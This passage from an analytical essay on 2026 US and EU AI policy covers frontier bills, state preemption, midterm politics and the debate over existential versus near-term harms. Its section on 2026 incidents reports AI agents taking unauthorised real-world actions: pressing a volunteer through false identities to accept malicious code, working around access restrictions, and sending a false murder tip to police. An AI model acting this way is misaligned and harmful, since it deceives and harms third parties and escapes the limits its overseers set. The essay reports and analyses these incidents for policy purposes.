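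Warnings from inside the industry can have the same effect. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main reason for the Senate talks. LaCasse also reports that, after recent cyber incidents, concern is growing in both parties about developers losing control of frontier models.

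These events made a distant danger easier to picture and gave security agencies a reason to act. Those agencies can act without a new statute or much public support, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models had shown. Concerns about near-term harms, by contrast, tend to reach government through courts, state legislatures and elections. Both sets of concerns can therefore advance at the same time until someone tries to combine them in one federal law.

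Attention that depends on an event can also fade quickly. In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public alarm rises suddenly and then declines as people realise what a solution would cost. On 10 September 2026, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* reported that senators might introduce their bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, more because the negotiators disagreed than because the public had lost interest, but the effect on the timetable was much the same.

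### What voters and candidates stressed in the 2026 midterms

Candidates had to take a position on AI and data centres, according to Hendrix's *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026). Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats airing advertisements against tech companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Jobs were another concern. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 member unions called for significant AI regulation at a June convention.

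*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. These votes were more about power, water and land than about what AI models do. The results show that people will vote against the industry when it wants to build nearby, but they don't show which safety rules people want.

Two polls appear to contradict each other on how much AI matters to voters. In a New York Times/Siena survey cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), less than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor.

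Both results can be true, because the first poll asked people for their single top issue and the second asked them to rate a subject it named. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living may well call data centres a major factor after seeing an electricity bill. Neither poll separated AI from data centres, so they cannot show whether voters would put a deepfake ban ahead of audits for frontier developers.

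Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Few voters named AI as their top issue, which supports Hashim's view, although a concern can influence a vote without being the main reason for it.

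Hashim nevertheless expects the new Congress to pass strong frontier legislation early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) identify a pressure in the other direction, because AI policies will have to make a difference that voters feel in their daily lives before the 2028 election. Voters would notice a lower electricity bill, but not an audit that prevented a catastrophe.

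Proposals on near-term harms and proposals on long-term risks will probably reach Congress in the same few months. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advises anyone who wants an AI law to prepare for the period right after the midterms and to pass the law before the next primaries begin. If Leicht is right, lawmakers who start with one subject may not have time for the other.

### The House draft of June 2026

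Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, Congress would set national rules for frontier developers, and in exchange the states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments before a bill's formal introduction.

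The bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defined such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 people being killed or injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation.

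The federal draft would also have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor within a year and undergo an audit every six months. The Illinois law will also require audits once that part takes effect, but Bullock worries that auditors there will compete to be the least troublesome, since the companies choose and pay them. Under the federal draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. The draft's weak point was that it did not clearly require developers to fix the problems auditors found.

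The preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the clause would not affect laws on the use of AI or general laws on civil rights, privacy, product liability and child sexual abuse material. It would end a California rule that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

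The unions and consumer groups that signed Demand Progress's letter did not object to frontier oversight and called some of the draft's provisions worth doing, but said Congress could pass them without a ban on state laws. They mainly argued that development and use are hard to separate. A developer that must stop its model from explaining how to build a bioweapon, producing sexual images of children or denying loans based on race has to train the model differently, and training is part of development. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about a model's behaviour.

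Bullock's reading of the case law partly supports them. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Courts might treat a chatbot law the same way if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It is less clear whether the draft would have overridden state laws on children's chatbots, since no existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

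The letter adds that the uncertainty alone could do damage: "Preemption does not have to win in court to win." An attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case to avoid years of litigation against a very rich company.

The three-year limit reassured few critics. If new flagship models keep arriving about every 11 days, roughly 100 would appear during the freeze. The AFL-CIO signed a statement, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that called for a federal floor states could build on and warned that a static framework would soon be obsolete. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, two union presidents said "Hard no" to the bill and called it a giveaway to the AI industry.

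The draft would have helped workers somewhat by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, and by funding training. But notice does not prevent a layoff, and the unions wanted to keep the option of stronger state laws.

Groups focused on catastrophic risk also opposed the exchange, although it offered them the most. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said this did not justify taking power from the states. The sharpest conflict was therefore over whether Congress or the states should make the rules, and advocates focused on near-term harms and those focused on long-term risks were mostly on the same side.

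Bullock, who works on catastrophic risks, calls the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He proposes instead that federal audits, transparency rules and incident reports replace only the equivalent state laws. That would meet most of the child safety groups' objections, because state child safety laws would survive, but it would offer less to companies that mainly want relief from those laws.

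The White House has meanwhile discussed a deal that would prioritise action on near-term harms. According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), the White House was working with Senator Marsha Blackburn on overriding some state AI laws in return for support for a children's online safety bill, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised digital replicas of people. Child safety groups were uncomfortable with that deal too. In both cases, supporters of a federal protection had to consider giving up state protections to get it.

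### The Senate draft reported in September

The Senate negotiators were Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have gone further than the House's by letting the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in federal court. It would also have given developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

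| | House draft, June 2026 | Senate draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Power over releases | No approval before release; attorneys general can seek injunctions for violations | Government can block unsafe models, subject to court review |
| State laws | Three-year freeze on laws that specifically regulate AI development | Federal override, with no published wording |
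| Main gains | Federal oversight of frontier developers; one national set of rules for companies | Stronger federal control over the most capable models |
| Main losses | States' power over AI development; possibly some child safety laws | States' power, to an unknown extent; developers' freedom to release |

The table is based on a published text for the House but only on news reports for the Senate. Consumer groups did not have the wording of the override, so they could not tell which state laws were at risk. The reported terms offered no new protection against discrimination or deepfakes, so people affected by these harms could only keep their existing protections or lose some of them.

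The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised her own concerns. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that by late September Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and any markup would have to wait until after the election.

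### Why the EU kept its rules on systemic risk

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but not those for the most capable models. Practical obstacles explain this better than a preference for tackling long-term risks first. Thousands of companies were still waiting for standards on high-risk systems, while the few developers of leading models already had a code of practice to follow. The Omnibus also banned nudifier apps, whose victims are easy to identify. Comparing the EU's choice with the American drafts suggests that a rule's prospects depend heavily on how many companies have to comply, how clear their duties are and whether the public can see the victims.

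### How much industry lobbying explains

The industry has had much less success passing laws than one might expect from its spending. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the 2025 moratorium from a budget bill. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* points out that neither attempt offered a meaningful federal standard in return. The House draft did offer one, which may be why it lasted longer as a basis for negotiation.

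Election spending also brought the industry little. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By Gage's count, the network lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, identifies one of these as the network's largest general-election bet. Most of its candidates in the three races were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so the defeats are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for the AI industry's support.

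The industry was also divided. Gage puts spending by groups that favour lighter regulation at $27.9 million and spending by groups that want stronger rules at $44.4 million. Anthropic, which has its own commercial interests, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind one of the groups that want stronger rules. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up the Senate deal, partly because the company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing injunction power. The claim is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution.

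The House draft is also hard to explain as simply a favour to industry, since Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found industry groups among its opponents. Lobbying better explains why preemption keeps returning to the negotiations than why a bill prioritises one kind of harm over another. Each time it returns, child safety groups, unions and AI safety groups have to use political capital to defend state laws, leaving them less to press for federal ones.

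## Whether warnings about long-term risk distract from near-term harms

Warnings about AI catastrophe do not seem to make people worry less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no consistent drop in concern in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. But the critics who began this debate also worried that such warnings would distract regulators and companies, and a survey of the public cannot show how these institutions spend their time and money.

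### The distraction argument

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in AI training on 28 March 2023. Four researchers known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied three days later. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI's harms are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations".

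Gebru and colleagues said the letter ignored three such harms. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media spreads prejudice and damages the public's sources of information. Power becomes concentrated in a few hands, which worsens inequality. The group wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media clearly and take responsibility for what their products generate.

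They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because it assigns responsibility to software rather than to the people who built and deployed it. Such language can mislead lawmakers as well as take up their time. A lawmaker who blames a future machine may never ask which company chose to sell the system that is harming someone today.

The charge that the letter addressed no current harms is a little too strong. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* quotes the letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs. It agrees that misinformation, safety and effects on work are real risks, though not in the way the letter implied. Gebru and colleagues themselves supported the letter's proposal for watermarks on synthetic media.

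In June 2023 the journal Nature made this argument in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's claim that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

The distraction argument combines claims about attention, company interests and evidence, and someone can accept one without the others. The claim about attention is the simplest. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said of the pause letter that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Lawmakers' time is limited, but a hearing on catastrophic risk takes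 time from near-term harms only if it replaces a hearing on those harms. It might instead replace one on trade or taxes, or it might interest lawmakers in AI and lead to more hearings on both.

Critics who say that warnings about long-term risk serve company interests usually give too little evidence for the claim. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called such warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the greatest risks of technology have come from people who use it to gain power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to use AI that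 way.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) checks this reasoning premise by premise. Investment in AI rose while people were talking about extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if the warnings had attracted money, it would not necessarily have drawn anyone away from current harms. Companies also talk a lot about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. Warnings could also distract if they were very abstract, concerned only AI systems that do not exist and explicitly played down current harms.

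The 2026 House draft is mixed evidence on this point because it offered companies relief from some state laws, but some industry groups still opposed it.

Some critics dismiss long-term risks as speculation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* calls them "imagined" and says that focusing on them does a disservice to people AI affects today. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender contrast such fears with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care, all of which have real victims. Critics are right that no AI catastrophe has happened yet, but that doesn't establish how likely one is. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* makes a stronger argument, which is that a malicious or careless person with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. That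 is a reason to work on misuse first, even if the long-term risks are real.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee could not rule out catastrophic risks, though it considered them less likely, and it noted that there were no early-warning indicators.

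### The risk of neglecting catastrophes

The opposite worry is that focusing on present harms leaves nobody watching for the worst outcomes. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks Nature's editors overlooked a basic rule of safety, which is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He calls this "big bang, low bar".

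Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Managers overruled the engineers who warned against launching in the cold, and seven people died. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

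Many AI researchers believe the risk is far above that limit. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Such answers are guesses and could be badly wrong, but they would have to be 500,000 times too high for the risk to fall to Price's limit.

One objection is that giving so much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous harm would rule out almost any activity. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone to hand over money by promising an impossibly large reward. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

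The rule covers when to take a danger seriously but not how much of a budget to spend on it, and this limit matters more to a regulator. An agency could agree fully with Price's article and still assign most of its staff to fraud and discrimination, because it knows how to reduce those harms and has few proven ways to prevent a loss of control. Price would probably not object, since the article recommends working on both and compares choosing only one to tying a hand behind one's back.

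### What the survey experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three studies with different participants, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

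The researchers randomly assigned participants in each study to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect participants' answers.

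Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they were asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions, and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

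People were more worried about immediate risks from the start. In Study 3, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both to have about equally large impacts.

The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because the two researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, an uncorrected 5% cut-off would produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

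| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
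| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the existential headlines raised fears of existential harm, but only by 0.28, or 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, and in Study 1 the rise was statistically clear. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings would have fallen.

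The exception is Study 2, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, about 5% of the scale. The drop narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level after correction. This is the best evidence for distraction in the experiments, but Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

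### What the experiments leave open

Some readers have treated this result as settling the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

The experiments measured how people reacted to five headlines in one survey, so they could not show what months of such coverage would do. They also fixed what each person read, whereas editors ordinarily decide which stories to print. Hoes and Gilardi remark that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins. If a story about extinction replaces one about biased hiring software, readers may learn less about biased software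 without caring less about it. Comparing readers with the control group, which read no headlines, does not capture this loss.

A survey respondent can worry about two dangers at once, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on one bill cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open questions about agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap".

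Hoes and Gilardi did ask whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI and, in Study 2, whether they supported policies on AI, but their main article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. Even a clear result on the petition would show only what voters want, which lawmakers often neglect.

A direct test of whether warnings about long-term risk distract from near-term harms would compare the hearings, staff hours and grants devoted to those harms before and after a wave of warnings. Single cases can mislead in either direction. When Senator Cruz cancelled his markup, for instance, child safety displaced catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

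There is also some evidence that campaigners on long-term risk depend on near-term harms to win public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Their study looked for ways to mobilise people and did not measure which risk is larger. If they are right, groups worried about catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms more often.

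### Proposals to join the two agendas

Several researchers think the two camps' goals conflict less than the camps suppose. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, pointed to path dependence, meaning that early choices about a technology can tightly limit later ones. A duty to document training data, for example, would help people who suffer discrimination today and give future regulators records they could not recreate. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan similarly argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

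Only some rules address both near-term harms and long-term risks. A ban on nudifier apps protects people from a cruel form of abuse but does almost nothing to prepare a government for a loss of control over AI. If officials favoured only measures that served both purposes, they would neglect harms that need their own remedy.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's four distinctions might have prevented a misunderstanding between Etzioni and Bostrom's defenders. But clearer language would not help two officials who already understand each other and are competing for the same budget.

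Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 for resolving the "battle" between short-term and long-term risks. Price says they make an argument similar to his own, that limited resources are a reason to work together because separate groups of specialists are inefficient. Working together would probably save money on incident databases and access to company records, but less on specialists, since a virologist who judges biological risks cannot easily take over an audit of mortgage software.

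Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas took a more political approach in 2021. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. Unions, child safety groups and AI safety groups did much the same when they jointly opposed the House draft.

Such an alliance is easiest to hold together when all its members oppose the same bill. It comes under strain when a government offers one side what it wants at the other's expense, such as strong oversight of frontier models in exchange for ending state anti-discrimination laws. The partners then have to discuss the priorities they had agreed to set aside.

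The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether an existential catastrophe has to be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions over many years, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Today's harms would then be early stages of the catastrophe.

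*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing AI systems could worsen dangers that already threaten humanity, and notes that AI could also reduce them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one of the AI experts asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk answered that people look for a rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

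The accumulative view has drawbacks for people who want to draw attention to present harms. A long chain from biased software to the collapse of society is at least as speculative as a machine takeover, so it is open to the same objection that critics raise against warnings of extinction. Nearly any social problem could also count as a step towards collapse, which makes the view a poor guide to priorities. And someone who loses a job or a home to a faulty algorithm deserves a remedy even if society is in no danger.

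*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate between utopia and dystopia nor a focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. Researchers in rich countries could settle the dispute between the two camps and still overlook people in the global South.

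### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents began to do, on a small scale, what loss-of-control researchers had warned about. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access open and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

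In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions happened in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5, or about one in five of its 43. This rate is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way for ordinary customers, because the safeguards were off, some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and some agents used what an earlier one had left online. AISI also could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. But agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had everything they needed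 to finish the task properly.

Anthropic disclosed another set of cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and reaching data behind access restrictions or fees. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

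In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

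These incidents fit both categories. They are near-term in every respect that Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish, since existing models caused them, they have already happened and their effects were mild. But safety researchers worry most about an AI system that pursues a goal past the limits people have set for it. Anthropic calls most of the October behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. AISI (2026) argues that this matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

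Someone persuaded by the Stochastic Parrots statement can read the same events differently. To them, the murder tip shows a company running experiments on other people's websites without asking, and talk of a misbehaving model hides the company's responsibility. Both readings support some of the same rules, such as duties to tell affected people promptly and to supervise agents that can reach the internet. A regulator could write either duty without first deciding which reading is right.

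The incidents did pull resources towards frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with measures such as slowing releases and pausing some training, and that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work. The European Commission's first inquiries under its new powers also concern escaped agents. These responses do not bring forward the EU's postponed rules on hiring software.

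## Rules designed to keep up with new models

Lawmakers have five main ways to keep rules current as models change. They can make developers follow their own published safety plans, as California does; put the details in a code that is easier to revise than a law, as the EU does; or rely on independent auditors, the subject of a law passed in Illinois. They can also require approval before release or limit how fast models may improve, but these two options exist only in proposals from members of the US Congress. The designs that react fastest require the most trust in developers, while those that give officials real control require experts whom governments have not yet hired.

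To compare the rules, suppose a large American developer released a model on 1 March and plans to ship an update six weeks later, on 12 April. Its tests show that the update is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer earns $10 billion a year, trained the model with more than 10^26 FLOP and sells it in the EU, so each rule would cover the developer once it takes effect.

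### Published safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it will do in that case, and how it draws on national and international standards. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

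The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes how state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 53 can adapt quickly because it leaves technical details to the companies. If researchers invent a better test, a developer can add it to its framework without waiting for the legislature. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published frameworks, even though the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

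*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. That evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later, which would ease the evidence dilemma. The approach depends on companies setting meaningful limits for themselves and on the state having people who can tell whether they have.

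In the example, the developer would have to apply the safeguards it committed to in its framework for models with this level of cyber ability. If the update counts as a substantially modified version, it would also have to publish a transparency report by 12 April, including a summary of its risk assessments. It would not need permission to release the update. Separately, the developer sends California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and it would ship two updates in that time.

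If the framework sets no limit for cyber ability, or sets a very high one, the law adds little beyond the report. The developer could also weaken the limit, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The chance that a journalist or rival might notice is some deterrent, but SB 53 does not let the state reject a framework for being too weak.

Much depends on how a framework is worded, and a company that writes its own can usually interpret it in its favour. For example, in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had treated the model's cyber ability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework then called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could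 also act autonomously for long periods.

California does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53. In November 2026 the state was still early in carrying out the law, and Singer and colleagues list basic choices it has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the developer in the example earns in about 53 minutes. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that lied in its report would risk more damage to its reputation than to its finances.

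The reporting rules set short deadlines. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. But as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the state definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, so the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have qualified. Singer and colleagues therefore want California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

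These laws mainly address long-term risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A framework can therefore omit biased hiring software. A wider definition of an incident would also help with near-term harms, but the state would have to read many more reports.

### A broad law with a code that is easier to revise

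The EU's AI Act leaves out most of the detail on how providers should assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts put that detail into a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, providers must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

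More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The AI Office can organise a revision of the code without a vote in the European Parliament, which is easier than amending the Act but still slow by the industry's standards. The first version took about ten months to draft and came out more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, and a developer on a six-week schedule would ship 17 updates in that time. The slow pace matters less where the standard is "state-of-the-art" methods, as it is in many parts of the code. That standard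 can rise between revisions, although companies and officials may disagree about where it stands.

For the 12 April update, a signatory would have to redo its assessment of cyber risk before the update reached EU customers and then send the AI Office a revised report. To allow the code's 20 business days for testing, it would have to start by about 15 March, only two weeks after its previous launch, or test snapshots while training continued. It could save time by reusing earlier results if the update were similar to a model it had already shown to be safe, but a marked gain in cyber ability would make that hard to justify.

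The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before launching the model. The office can ask questions, demand access or open an investigation, but it will probably do so afterwards. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights.

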